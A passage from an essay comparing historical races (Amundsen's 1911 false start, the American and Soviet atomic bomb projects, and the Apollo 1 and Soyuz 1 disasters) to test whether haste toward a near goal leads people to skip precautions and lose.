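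The best evidence that rivalry caused the mistake comes from Hjalmar Johansen, the most experienced polar traveller in the party. He wrote in his diary during the journey that one could not think only of getting "to the Pole before the English".

### Turning back

The first three days went well. The dogs were so eager that the teams kept running into one another, and on 10 September the party covered 18½ miles. The next morning, the temperature was −55°C, and the breath of men and dogs froze into a fog so thick that the drivers could not see the team in front.

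On 12 September, it was −52°C with a wind in their faces. Some of the dogs shivered constantly, and the men had to lift them to their feet to harness them. The liquid in the compasses froze, and the men could only guess where the sun was. They stopped after about four miles and built two snow huts. Amundsen decided to give up the attempt, writing in his diary that he would never risk men and animals by stubbornly continuing just because they had started. He wrote that they had to move carefully if they were to win, because "one false move, and everything can be lost". Olav Bjaaland, one of the drivers, thought they would otherwise have frozen to death.

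Amundsen went on for two more days before turning round, so that the men could leave their loads at a depot at 80° south for the next attempt. They reached it on 14 September, in −56°C, unloaded the sledges and started back the same morning.

The next evening, still 46 miles from Framheim, Helmer Hanssen took off his stockings and found that one of his heels had gone white and hard, "like a lump of tallow". Jørgen Stubberud then found that he had the same trouble.

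Amundsen was able to turn back, as he had expected, but he was wrong to think this made the early start safe. The worst danger came on the way home, when the men sat still on empty sledges in extreme cold, in boots so stiff that they cut off circulation, and the dogs were wearing out. By going on to the depot, Amundsen had also exposed them all to two more days of cold, though this did help him on the October journey.

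### The last day

On 16 September, Amundsen decided to cover the remaining distance in one stretch. He rode with Oscar Wisting, whose dogs were the strongest, and they and Hanssen soon left the others behind. They reached Framheim at four in the afternoon. Bjaaland, Stubberud and Sverre Hassel came in early in the evening, but Johansen and Lieutenant Kristian Prestrud did not arrive until half past midnight, and Amundsen wrote, "Heaven knows what they had been doing on the way!"

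The men behind him gave a much less cheerful account. Stubberud, whose feet were frostbitten, recalled sitting alone on his sledge with no tent, stove or fuel and only a few biscuits, waiting for someone to catch up. Johansen asked Hassel to wait with him for Prestrud. Hassel refused because they were 16 miles from home without a stove or paraffin, and a third man would not have helped. He gave Johansen his tent and went on.

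Johansen waited about two hours for Prestrud, who arrived with badly frostbitten feet and dogs that could hardly pull an empty sledge. Johansen brought him in through darkness and fog at −51°C, and they found the base by the dogs' barking. The American Museum of Natural History credits Johansen with saving Prestrud from freezing to death, and May writes that the early start nearly killed Prestrud.

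At breakfast the next morning, Amundsen asked why the two had been so late. Johansen told him that a leader should not leave his men behind. "I don't call it an expedition. It's panic," he said (National Geographic, 2011). Amundsen replied that he had needed to get Hanssen and Stubberud indoors because of their feet. This was a weak defence, since Stubberud was one of the men he had left behind.

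Amundsen wrote in his diary that he could not forgive Johansen for speaking in front of the others. He removed Johansen from the polar party in writing that day and asked the other men one by one for their loyalty. In his book, he wrote only that "circumstances had arisen" that made him divide the party. Bjaaland thought Johansen should have kept quiet, while Stubberud, many years later, called Amundsen's orders on the last day of the retreat a mistake.

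### The second start

Amundsen set 15 October as the earliest date for a new attempt and was prepared to wait longer. The men altered their boots for the fourth time. Bjaaland shot a seal on 24 September, and petrels arrived five days later, both more reliable signs of spring than two mild days.

Five men left on 19 October: Amundsen, Bjaaland, Hanssen, Hassel and Wisting. Johansen and Stubberud went east to explore King Edward VII Land under Prestrud, who had far less polar experience than Johansen. Amundsen presented the smaller party as an improvement. Eight men had needed four hours to get ready in the morning, and he hoped five men in one tent could do it in two. The food in the depots would also last five men much longer.

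They took four sledges with 13 dogs each. In the next chapter of *The South Pole*, Amundsen writes that the sledges were so light at first that the men could ride on them, because their supplies were already stored at 80° south. The temperature on the second day was −24°C.

The journey was still dangerous. On 21 October, Bjaaland's sledge slid into a crevasse, and the men barely saved it and its dogs. Later that day, Hanssen wanted to save time by going straight through another field of crevasses. Amundsen agreed against his better judgement. After the leading dogs had fallen through twice, he ordered everyone to turn back and go round, although Hanssen insisted that they were nearly across.

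There was still friction in the party after the quarrel. Lantz, in *Conflict and cohesion on Amundsen's South Pole journey*, finds disputes over rations, navigation and judgement in the diaries of the men who went to the Pole. They still reached it on 14 December, 34 days before Scott.

### Why the mistake did not cost him the Pole

Amundsen had supplies, dogs and men to spare. The American Museum of Natural History's *Amundsen Expedition Timeline* dates the first depot journey to 10 February 1911, when three sledges each carried about 770 pounds of supplies. By winter, the Norwegians had depots as far as 82° south. They had about 90 dogs in September and needed only 52 in October, so they could lose a few and still go. Three of the original eight men could also drop out without ending the attempt.

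He also turned back early enough. The party had been out for only four days, flags every two kilometres marked much of the way home, and the whole summer still lay ahead. If he had pressed on until the dogs collapsed, the depots and spare animals might not have helped him. By retreating, he gave up a few weeks that were of little value for travel and kept the chance to try again.

Amundsen called the September journey a good trial run and said the only losses were some frozen heels and a few dogs. He was partly right, because the supplies he left at 80° south did help in October. But he could have taken them there in milder weather, and he didn't count Johansen among the losses. His haste did the most harm to the two men who got back last, neither of whom reached the Pole.

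The men were also lucky with the weather. Stubberud thought that a blizzard on the last day would have put him in serious danger, and Johansen and Prestrud were out for hours longer. National Geographic describes the false start as a reminder that Amundsen's victory was never inevitable. A worse disaster would have left the Pole to Scott but ruined only Amundsen's own attempt, which is the mildest of the three ways to lose.

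Amundsen believed that a rival might be about to set off, so he hurried and cut short a precaution he had planned, but he still reached the Pole. The case supports most of the argument about rushing, but not the last step, that rushing makes people lose the goal. It is weaker evidence that the nearness of a goal makes people rush, because there is no earlier period to compare it with, when the same men were racing for the Pole but thought it far away.

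### Scott's death

Scott and four companions reached the Pole on 17 January 1912 and died on the way back. Their expedition is a poor example of rushing, although it is the more famous disaster. Scott started later than Amundsen and planned a slow journey, expecting to return no earlier than late March. He died at about that time in his last camp, 11 miles from a large depot and months after the race had ended.

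Historians still disagree about why Scott's party died. *Why didn't they ask Evans?* (Turney, 2017) discusses the possible role of Scott's second-in-command, Lieutenant Edward Evans. Scott may well have left himself too little margin. In September, he wrote that he could go over his figures again and again "without detecting a flaw". This shows overconfidence, but calling him an example of rushing would require evidence that he cut his margins to beat Amundsen.

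## The American and Soviet atomic bomb projects, 1942 to 1949

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb hurried to beat Germany, which had already given up trying to build one. Amundsen also overestimated his rival's speed, but Scott did set out for the Pole.

The Americans had good reason to worry about a German bomb at first. German chemists had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, was working for the German government. Many scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, were refugees from the Nazis. In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans did, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about German work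 and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own. This was sensible, but the warning also helped him argue for speeding up his laboratory's work.

### Why Germany dropped out

Germany decided against a full bomb programme that same month, though research continued on a small scale. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) gives three reasons. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the nuclear physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war. Other weapons needed the same scarce raw materials and workers. Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* dates the German conclusion that a bomb was unlikely to succeed only to before the end of 1942.

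In the summer of 1942, American and German scientists knew roughly the same physics but disagreed about how near a bomb was. The Americans thought they could have one in time to use it and began to build factories, while the Germans thought they could not and built none. This fits the first two steps of the argument rather well, although Germany's shortages make the comparison less clear, because a country that can't spare the workers may hold back however near the goal is.

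The Germans did not think a rival was close behind them either. Time reported that Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who investigated their work for the US Army, told a Senate hearing after the war that top German physicists had thought atomic weapons "a hundred years away" and the Allies even further from success. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the three or four years in Belfield's account, but both put the bomb beyond the end of the war. *Bomb Apologetics* describes the astonishment of ten German physicists, interned in England, when they heard about Hiroshima.

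### Belfield's argument that the race was an illusion

Belfield concludes that the scientists who campaigned for the bomb and then built it mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The Soviet Union caught up within four years of the war only because its spies had taken so much from the American project. Belfield speculates that if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the great powers might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it.

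His second example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The CIA and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers before they took off. Daniel Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks on the problem during his first summer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He doubted that he would live to collect a pension, so he didn't join the pension scheme.

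In 1961, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, while the United States had about 40. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but he had not built enough to disarm the United States in the only years when he might have done so. Belfield thinks the scare made the missile build-up happen about five years earlier.

In both cases, the Americans were right that they could reach the goal soon, but they wrongly took a rival's ability to race as evidence that it was racing. Belfield offers the two cases as a warning to anyone who might join a sprint to AGI out of fear of China.

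One reader objected that this was hindsight. The reader argued that nobody in Washington in 1942 could rule out a German bomb, and that a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one justified the project. Belfield largely agreed, and had already written that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew.

Another reader complained that Belfield had built his case on two overestimates of an enemy and said little about underestimates, such as the American expectation that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a bomb. Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale and was making no claim about which mistake is more common. His argument holds up as a cautionary tale, but his estimate that the American project hastened the bomb by a decade is a guess about what Americans would have done if they had not feared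 Hitler.

### Learning that the rival had gone

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb project was making no real progress, partly because British agents could so easily keep track of Heisenberg. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not treat the question as settled while any doubt remained. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. When he briefed some of them again in June, he spoke of the race in the past tense.

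Groves had also set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got toward a bomb. Its scientific head, Goudsmit, examined captured papers and laboratories and concluded in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. He wanted confirmation, which came in the spring of 1945, when the Allies seized the German scientists and their materials.

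Preston (2017) defends the Allies by arguing that they did not know there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered. This is true if knowing means being certain. Groves wanted proof that there was no threat, which he could get only by occupying Germany. But by any ordinary standard of evidence, the people in charge had known since late 1944 that they were probably not racing anyone.

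Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, resigned when he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project long before. He had joined to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In an interview in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had doubted for some time that his presence was justified, but had stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, he also recalled "a disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when he heard Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

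Rotblat was the only scientist who left for this reason. Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, wrote that officials, fearing that others would follow, threatened to deport Rotblat if he shared his reasons. But as one of Belfield's readers noted, the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information. Most of those who had joined because of a race with Germany stayed after learning that there was no race. The Americans did not slow their missile programme after 1961 either.

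### Faster after Germany's surrender

In 1954, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, testified at a government hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints his testimony. He said the pace of work had changed after Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, "but it was upward". He did not think they had ever worked harder to speed things up than between the surrender and the use of the bomb on Japan. They wanted to have the bomb ready in case the military needed it, and before the war was over.

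President Truman was due to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, near Berlin, on 17 July, and American officials wanted to know by then whether the bomb worked. Oppenheimer told the hearing that he had been under great pressure to finish before the meeting. Groves set the first test, called Trinity, for 16 July, although the project's meteorologist expected thunderstorms and had recommended other days. Rain could have brought concentrated radioactive dust down on people nearby. The storms came, and Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the test by an hour and a half to let them pass.

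That is the clearest sign in the American case of a schedule overriding a precaution, though the two men did not ignore the weather. More often, haste reduced efficiency. Oppenheimer had proposed changes to the bomb that would have made better use of its scarce material, but Groves rejected them because they would have delayed the first bombs. Oppenheimer said that he and Groves may have disagreed about the length of the delay, but that "the very fact that any delay was involved was unacceptable".

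His evidence lets us compare the same people when the goal was far off and when it was close, which is rarely possible. In a written statement to the hearing, he recalled that in the early days success was uncertain and nobody knew how long the work would take. By 1945, success was "almost assured". The work sped up as the goal came near, even though the rival was no longer competing.

Other things changed too. Japan was still fighting, and each month of war killed many people, which was a reason to hurry even without a competitor. A bomb finished after the war would have been too late to serve its purpose, and Groves would have had to account to Congress for the nearly $2 billion he had spent. Some officials were also beginning to think about the Soviet Union. The Russian biologist and historian Medvedev writes in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that by the end of 1944 everyone could see that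 the war in Europe would end without atomic weapons, but that having them had begun to serve other purposes for the United States.

Oppenheimer's testimony is not enough to separate these motives, but the bomb's nearness probably mattered to most of them. If the bomb had still been five years away in May 1945, neither the Potsdam conference nor the end of the Pacific war would have given anyone at Los Alamos a reason to work through the night. People rush to meet a deadline only when they have some chance of meeting it. A near goal can therefore make people hurry even without a rival, as long as something else would make success less valuable if they were late.

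### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

The American project kept some important precautions throughout. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned his colleagues that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse. The heat from that fusion might make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, but others kept checking.

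A nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere only if fusion in the hot air released energy faster than the air lost it as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They deliberately made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the air always lost energy at least 1.6 times as fast as it gained it. But they recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

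The safety factor of 1.6 rested on pessimistic assumptions, so the real margin was much wider. A true margin of 1.6 would have been alarmingly small for a risk of ending life on Earth. The written report came a year after Trinity, so the people who approved the test had relied on earlier versions of the reasoning.

This was the worst of the three ways to lose, in which one failure ends everyone's chance, and the physicists took it seriously even though they believed they were in a race with Hitler. But the precaution took a few people only some weeks of calculation and delayed nothing. We don't know what Groves would have done if they had found a one-in-a-thousand chance and needed another year for a better answer. According to Belfield, the Germans saw the same doubt as another reason not to build a bomb, but they had already decided that it would come too late.

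### The spare channels at Hanford

The second precaution, adding spare fuel channels to the plutonium reactors, cost much more. The project needed plutonium, a metal that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor, and the chemical company DuPont built the production reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. The physicists calculated that about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel would be enough, but DuPont's engineers, who were used to factories not working as planned, insisted on 2,004. Some of the physicists in Chicago complained that the company's caution was wasting time they needed to beat the Germans.

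The first reactor started up in September 1944, ran for several hours and then lost power until it stopped. The next day it started again, then lost power again. John Wheeler and Enrico Fermi, two of the project's physicists, worked out why. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays within hours into xenon-135, a gas that absorbs so many neutrons that the chain reaction stops. Once enough of the xenon has decayed, the reaction can start again.

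More fuel would supply enough neutrons to overcome the xenon, and DuPont had built extra channels to hold it. Workers loaded these channels over the following months, and early in 1945 Los Alamos began to receive the plutonium that went into the Trinity device and the Nagasaki bomb. A reactor with only 1,500 channels would have had to run at far lower power until it was rebuilt, and the July test would almost certainly have been delayed.

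DuPont's margin slowed the design but saved more time later, so the careful choice was also the faster one. Nobody could have known this in advance, because no one had foreseen how strongly xenon would affect the reactor. Many spare margins are never used, and those do not become famous. Still, Hanford is an exception to the third step of the argument, because people who were in a great hurry and thought their enemy was ahead kept an expensive precaution that their own experts called unnecessary. It probably helped that the decision was made by engineers whose reputations did not depend on the physicists' calculations.

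### The Soviet reactor repair of 1949

After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union could no longer be the first to build an atomic bomb. It still hurried, because each year of delay left the United States as the only country with one. The Soviet state was willing to sacrifice other people's health to end that monopoly sooner.

Uranium was the main obstacle for the Soviet project. Medvedev writes that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, asked for 200 tonnes of the pure metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for an industrial one, when he had only 700 grams of powder. Donkeys carried the first ore along mountain paths, up to 100 kilos at a time. In December 1944, Stalin handed uranium mining to the secret police under Lavrentiy Beria, who put prisoners and deported minorities to work. By 1947, the Central Asian mines were producing enough ore for almost 25 tonnes of metal a year, and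 output doubled in 1948. At that rate, filling the industrial reactor once would have taken about three years. Most of the uranium loaded into it in 1948 came from captured German stocks or from mines in Czechoslovakia and Germany.

The reactor stood at Chelyabinsk-40, a closed site in the Urals later known as Mayak. Construction began long before there was enough uranium to run it, and by the end of 1947 the builders included more than 20,000 prisoners. The reactor started up in June 1948. Within months, the aluminium tubes that held the fuel were corroding and leaking, and pieces of fuel were swelling and sticking. In January 1949, the managers had to shut the reactor down and replace the tubes.

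The managers could get the fuel out in two ways. The safer way was to drop it through the bottom of the reactor into a pool of water, the usual route for spent fuel. The water would have shielded the workers, but the drop would have damaged the fuel's metal casings, and Kurchatov had no second load of uranium. The managers chose the faster way, which was to pull the pieces up into the reactor hall, sort the sound ones from the damaged ones and put the sound ones back.

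The reactor was running again by the end of March, after workers had lifted out and sorted tens of thousands of highly radioactive pieces of fuel. Kurchatov himself had helped with the sorting. According to Soviet dose records that became public decades later, the reactor's staff received an average of about 0.94 sieverts in 1949, nearly 50 times today's usual limit for nuclear workers, which averages 0.02 sieverts a year. *Mayak, Russia*, an account of the site's effects on health, reports an average external dose of about 1.2 sieverts for the 10,000 workers hired there before 1959. That figure covers their whole time at the plant, and the reactor's staff came close to it in 1949 alone.

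*Mayak, Russia* estimates that a dose of 1.2 sieverts would cause cancer in about 24 per cent of those workers. This assumes a much higher risk per sievert than radiation authorities normally use, so the true share may be considerably smaller. Some workers would also have developed radiation sickness at these doses.

The historian Kate Brown describes the leaders of the Mayak plant as rushing to produce the first bomb cores and end the American monopoly. But she also found that they cut corners on training, facilities, worker safety and radiation monitoring to save money, and that security officials kept workers ignorant of the harm the materials could do. Much of the everyday danger at Mayak might therefore have existed without a race.

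The repair is better evidence for the argument, because the managers had a safer method available and rejected it to save time. The uranium shortage complicates this a little. With a spare load of fuel, the safe repair might have delayed them by weeks instead of many months or years, and they might have accepted it.

The rushed repair worked. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union successfully tested its first atomic bomb, using plutonium from the Mayak reactor (Füglister 2017, *Kyshtym*). The Soviet leaders skipped a precaution and got what they wanted, so this case, like Amundsen's, supports the first three steps of the argument and contradicts the fourth.

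The harm fell on people who had little say in the matter. Workers could hardly refuse exposure to radiation when they did not know what it could do to them, and prisoners had no choice at all. Medvedev cites a December 1948 order that sent 2,000 prisoners to a labour camp in the far east when their sentences ended, because they had helped to build the secret town where scientists designed the bomb. Kurchatov shared the danger he had helped to create, but a manager who answered to Beria probably had more to fear from missing a deadline than from radiation.

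### The next sprint

The Soviet test put the Americans back in a race, this time against a rival they knew had a bomb. In October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The advisers thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years, but they unanimously opposed the crash programme because they believed it might leave the United States weaker.

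In this case, the experts did not want to hurry, even though the goal looked fairly near and a rival was close behind. They did not set the schedule, however, and in January 1950 Truman announced that the work would go ahead. The committee was in session that day and turned at once to the technical problems. Oppenheimer testified that it never again asked whether the decision was wise.

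## The Moon race, 1966 to 1972

In 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union later began its own secret landing programme. By January 1967, NASA had less than three years left to meet the deadline, and the Soviet Union had not sent anyone into space since March 1965. Within three months, each country had lost a crew in a new spacecraft.

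### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were strapped into their spacecraft on top of a rocket in Florida, rehearsing the first crewed Apollo flight, which was due in February. The rocket was unfuelled, and nobody had classed the rehearsal as hazardous. At 6.31 pm, the crew reported a fire. It used up all the oxygen in the cabin in about 25 seconds, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968).

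The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure and more than three times the pressure planned for space. Many materials that barely burn in air burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove, and once the fire had raised the pressure inside, nobody could have opened it. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch like the ones on its earlier spacecraft. It decided against one because it feared the hatch might open by accident in space, and the rush to reach the Moon had little to do with that decision.

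NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* (1967) did not identify the exact cause of the fire, but the board thought it most probably began with an electric arc near the floor. The wires had Teflon insulation, which resists fire well but wears through easily. Investigators found many examples of poor wiring and a wrench socket left inside the spacecraft. The ground crew took about five minutes to open the hatches, too late to revive the astronauts. No fire or medical team was standing by, so the first doctor took about twelve minutes to arrive.

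People had warned NASA about fire. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, describes a discussion in March 1965 about whether to add a second gas to the cabin. Managers decided that pure oxygen was safer, simpler and lighter, and that the best protection was to keep flammable materials out. The book also reports that in September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft programme, about fires on the ground. Three weeks before the accident, NASA's medical director for crewed flight complained that hazardous materials were harder to eliminate from Apollo than from its predecessors.

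The board concluded that the Apollo team, absorbed in the difficult problems of space travel, had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". Its eleven findings do not mention schedule pressure, but several describe what we would expect from people in a hurry. North American Aviation, the contractor, delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders still to carry out, and engineers issued another 623 after delivery. Staff received 209 pages of revised test procedures the evening before the test and four more the next morning. They went ahead with the test on a spoken agreement, without completing and signing the list of conditions that had to be met first. The board did not think the late revisions had contributed to the accident.

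In December 1965, General Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo, sent the contractor a severe report on its management. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* quotes his team as having "little confidence" that the company would meet its schedule and performance commitments. NASA officials testified that these problems were unrelated to the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy pointed out that when Phillips's team inspected the factory, the company was building the spacecraft that later burned, but they did not blame the fire on the faults he had found.

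The Senate committee blamed complacency for the Apollo 1 fire. NASA had used pure oxygen for years in its Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without a fatal fire, and hundreds of trained people, including the astronauts, had stopped seeing it as dangerous. This complacency could have developed without a race.

The best evidence that the schedule mattered is a statement by James Webb, the head of NASA, quoted in a footnote to the committee's report. He told the committee in November 1967 that the redesigned spacecraft used some knowledge that NASA had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was removing as much flammable material as possible from the cabin. If he meant that NASA knew before the fire that it should do this, then it had put off an important precaution to save time, probably without realizing how dangerous the delay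 was.

### Soyuz 1

On 9 March 1967, General Nikolai Kamanin, the head of cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviet Union was not in such a hurry. Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 six weeks later.

The plan was for a second Soyuz to follow with three men on board. The two ships would dock, and two of the men would climb across to Komarov's ship in spacesuits. Soviet engineers had never docked two spacecraft, and the new Soyuz had had problems since it left the factory. Drew Ex Machina, a website on the history of spaceflight, reports that inspectors found 2,123 defects in the first flight model, and that testing and repairing it took four months instead of one. Two of seven drop tests of the landing system also failed.

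All three uncrewed launches had gone wrong:

- In November 1966, the first Soyuz used up the fuel for its main attitude-control system within about a quarter of an hour. Controllers eventually brought it down, but it was so far off course that it blew itself up over the Pacific.
- In December, the engines shut down on the pad. The escape system then fired unexpectedly and started a fire, and the rocket exploded, killing one person.
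- In February 1967, a hole burned through the heat shield of the third Soyuz, which sank in the Aral Sea. Anyone on board would have died.

The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes the debate that followed. The design bureau, led by Vasilii Mishin since its founder, Sergei Korolev, died in 1966, asked the engineers responsible for each system whether to fly another uncrewed test. Most recommended going straight to a crewed flight. Some people argued that a pilot could have dealt with the failures of the automatic controls. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head, objected that the new heat shield needed more testing, and at least two other senior men opposed the launch at various stages, but majority votes overruled them all.

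In March, Kamanin told the government's defence-industry commission that he had full confidence in the flight. On 14 April, technical staff reported at least 101 faults in the two ships. The next day, Kamanin wrote in his diary that the earlier flights had been different and "Today there is not such confidence in victory." He still did not think he had strong enough grounds to object.

The political pressure is well documented. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Dmitrii Ustinov, the party secretary responsible for space, wanted a crewed flight soon because May Day was approaching and 1967 was the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution. NASA had flown ten crews in its Gemini spacecraft while the cosmonauts waited. According to Drew Ex Machina, some people also saw the Apollo fire as a chance to pull ahead. Mishin said in 1990 that his bureau had never been allowed to work in peace, but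 he denied that deadlines had caused mistakes. He said that no supervisor would have approved the flight without being certain that their system worked.

Soyuz 1 reached orbit on 23 April, but one of its two solar panels failed to open. Sensors that Komarov needed to point the ship also failed, and Mishin cancelled the second launch. The next day, Komarov managed to bring the ship out of orbit. A small parachute opened but did not pull hard enough to draw the main one out of its container. The reserve parachute then tangled with the small one, which was still attached. The capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour.

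The official inquiry concluded that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the parachute container and jammed the main parachute. Boris Chertok, a senior engineer at the bureau, later blamed rough, sticky walls inside the container. He wrote that workers had left the parachute containers uncovered while baking the capsule's heat-resistant coating, apparently because the covers weren't ready. Some factory workers angrily denied this. On either account, The Space Review points out, the second ship had the same fault, and its three men would almost certainly have died too.

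None of the earlier launches had tested the parachute properly. One capsule blew up before landing, another never left the pad, and the hole in the third let the pressure equalize. One more uncrewed flight with an intact capsule would probably have revealed the fault. This isn't certain, because at least four drop tests had missed it, which investigators put down to chance. The fault was on none of the lists of defects, and nobody who objected to the launch was worried about the parachute, but testing the whole ship could still have protected Komarov.

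Transcripts of Komarov's conversations with the ground show him calm and precise, though he once shouted that the solar panel was producing no current and repeated it when the controllers did not hear him properly. There is no record of what he said at the end, because his own recorder burned in the crash and the radio antennas he would have used during descent were on the parachute lines. Popular accounts nevertheless have him weeping with rage as he fell, cursing the engineers, or saying goodbye to his wife while American listening posts recorded him. A Soviet official's 1996 memoir mentions a German recording in which Komarov supposedly said "I'm dying", but an assessment in The Space Review found the account too inconsistent to trust.

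### How the two programmes used the delay

A few weeks before the fire, Grissom had said he hoped an accident would not delay the programme. The fire delayed Apollo's first crewed flight by about 20 months, to October 1968. The Soviet Union did not fly another crew until the same month, 18 months after Komarov's death.

NASA treated the fire as a reason to search the whole spacecraft for faults. About 1,500 people supported the investigation. Investigators took apart the burned spacecraft and a nearly identical one, and the board published its report in ten weeks. Engineers redesigned the hatch, removed most of the flammable material from the cabin and set fire to full-scale models to see how flames would spread. NASA also set up a flight safety office independent of the people who ran the flights. *Chariots for Apollo* observes that the delay also helped the lunar module, the Saturn V rocket,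 the computers and the simulators catch up.

The Soviet inquiry was secret and more limited. Ustinov, who had pressed for the flight, led the investigation. His commission had identified a probable cause by June 1967, and the bureau widened and polished the parachute container, made it conical and added a separate way to release the small parachute. The parachutes' chief designer lost his job after two more failures in tests. The inquiry seems to have done little about the habit of outvoting people who wanted more tests. But the engineers did fly a series of uncrewed Soyuz ships, including pairs that docked automatically, before risking another cosmonaut. In January 1969, two crews completed the transfer between ships that had been planned for Komarov's mission. Haste had led to his death and delayed the mission by 21 months, but it did not end the Soyuz programme.

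NASA's investigation was hardly independent either, since most of the board's members worked for NASA, and newspapers complained about this. But NASA had to answer to Congress in public. The Senate committee wrote that safety came first "even at the expense of target dates", although it also called a landing after 1969 regrettable. Senators Brooke and Percy went further, saying that missing the deadline would be no disaster.

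Both sides were also lucky that the Soviet programme stopped less than three months after NASA's, without any agreement between them. NASA would have found it harder to stop for 20 months if cosmonauts had been docking ships and preparing to fly round the Moon.

### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

In January 1968, NASA planned to fly the Saturn V, its Moon rocket, twice more without a crew and then to practise with crews in Earth orbit. The rocket's first flight, the previous November, had been a great success. On the second, in April, the rocket shook violently along its length, two of the five second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine, which would have to send a crew on towards the Moon, failed to restart. NASA still dropped the third uncrewed flight, on condition that engineers could fix these faults.

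That summer, the lunar module fell too far behind schedule to fly in December. In August, George Low, who had replaced Shea, proposed that the next Saturn V crew go without it and circle the Moon but not land. The flight would give NASA its first experience of navigating and communicating at that distance. Webb was startled but allowed preparations to begin.

The CIA thought Soviet cosmonauts might fly round the Moon within months. Frank Borman, who was to command Apollo 8, recalled being told this when he was offered the new mission. Low gave the lunar module's delay as his reason for the change. Waiting for the module would have wasted months, so the plan made sense even without a Soviet threat, but the intelligence probably made senior officials more willing to accept the risk. The threat was more real than the missile gap had been. In September 1968, an uncrewed Soviet ship, Zond 5, flew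 round the Moon and returned to Earth with two live tortoises.

NASA skipped several planned steps but kept precautions that bore directly on the new mission. It put off its final decision until the Apollo 7 crew had tested the redesigned spacecraft in Earth orbit, which they did for eleven days in October, firing the main engine eight times. Engineers found the cause of the Saturn V's shaking and tested a fix on the ground. The Apollo 8 crew would check their ship in Earth orbit before leaving, then follow a path that would swing them round the Moon and back towards Earth without further action. They would use the main engine to enter lunar orbit only after testing it on the way. Nobody could rescue them if it then failed to fire again.

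Borman and his two companions left on 21 December, circled the Moon ten times and returned safely to Earth on 27 December. Their success put NASA well on the way to a Moon landing seven months later.

Apollo 8 is the Moon race's strongest counterexample to the argument that rushing undermines safety and success. With its deadline close and a Soviet success seemingly even closer, NASA abandoned a cautious plan for a faster one. The faster plan worked, partly because managers changed the order of the tests instead of merely cutting them. NASA had also just spent 20 months rebuilding the spacecraft, and the flight would have been reckless without that work.

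Apollo 8's flight was still a gamble, and its safe return does not show how good the odds were. In April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 as it flew to the Moon, and the crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 had no lunar module, so the same explosion would have killed its crew.

Soviet managers were more careful in autumn 1968 than they had been in 1967. They refused to put cosmonauts on a Zond spacecraft until the uncrewed flights had gone well. In November, Zond 6 lost its cabin air and crashed, which would have killed a crew. The Soviets lost the race to send people round the Moon partly because they waited.

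### The N1 rocket

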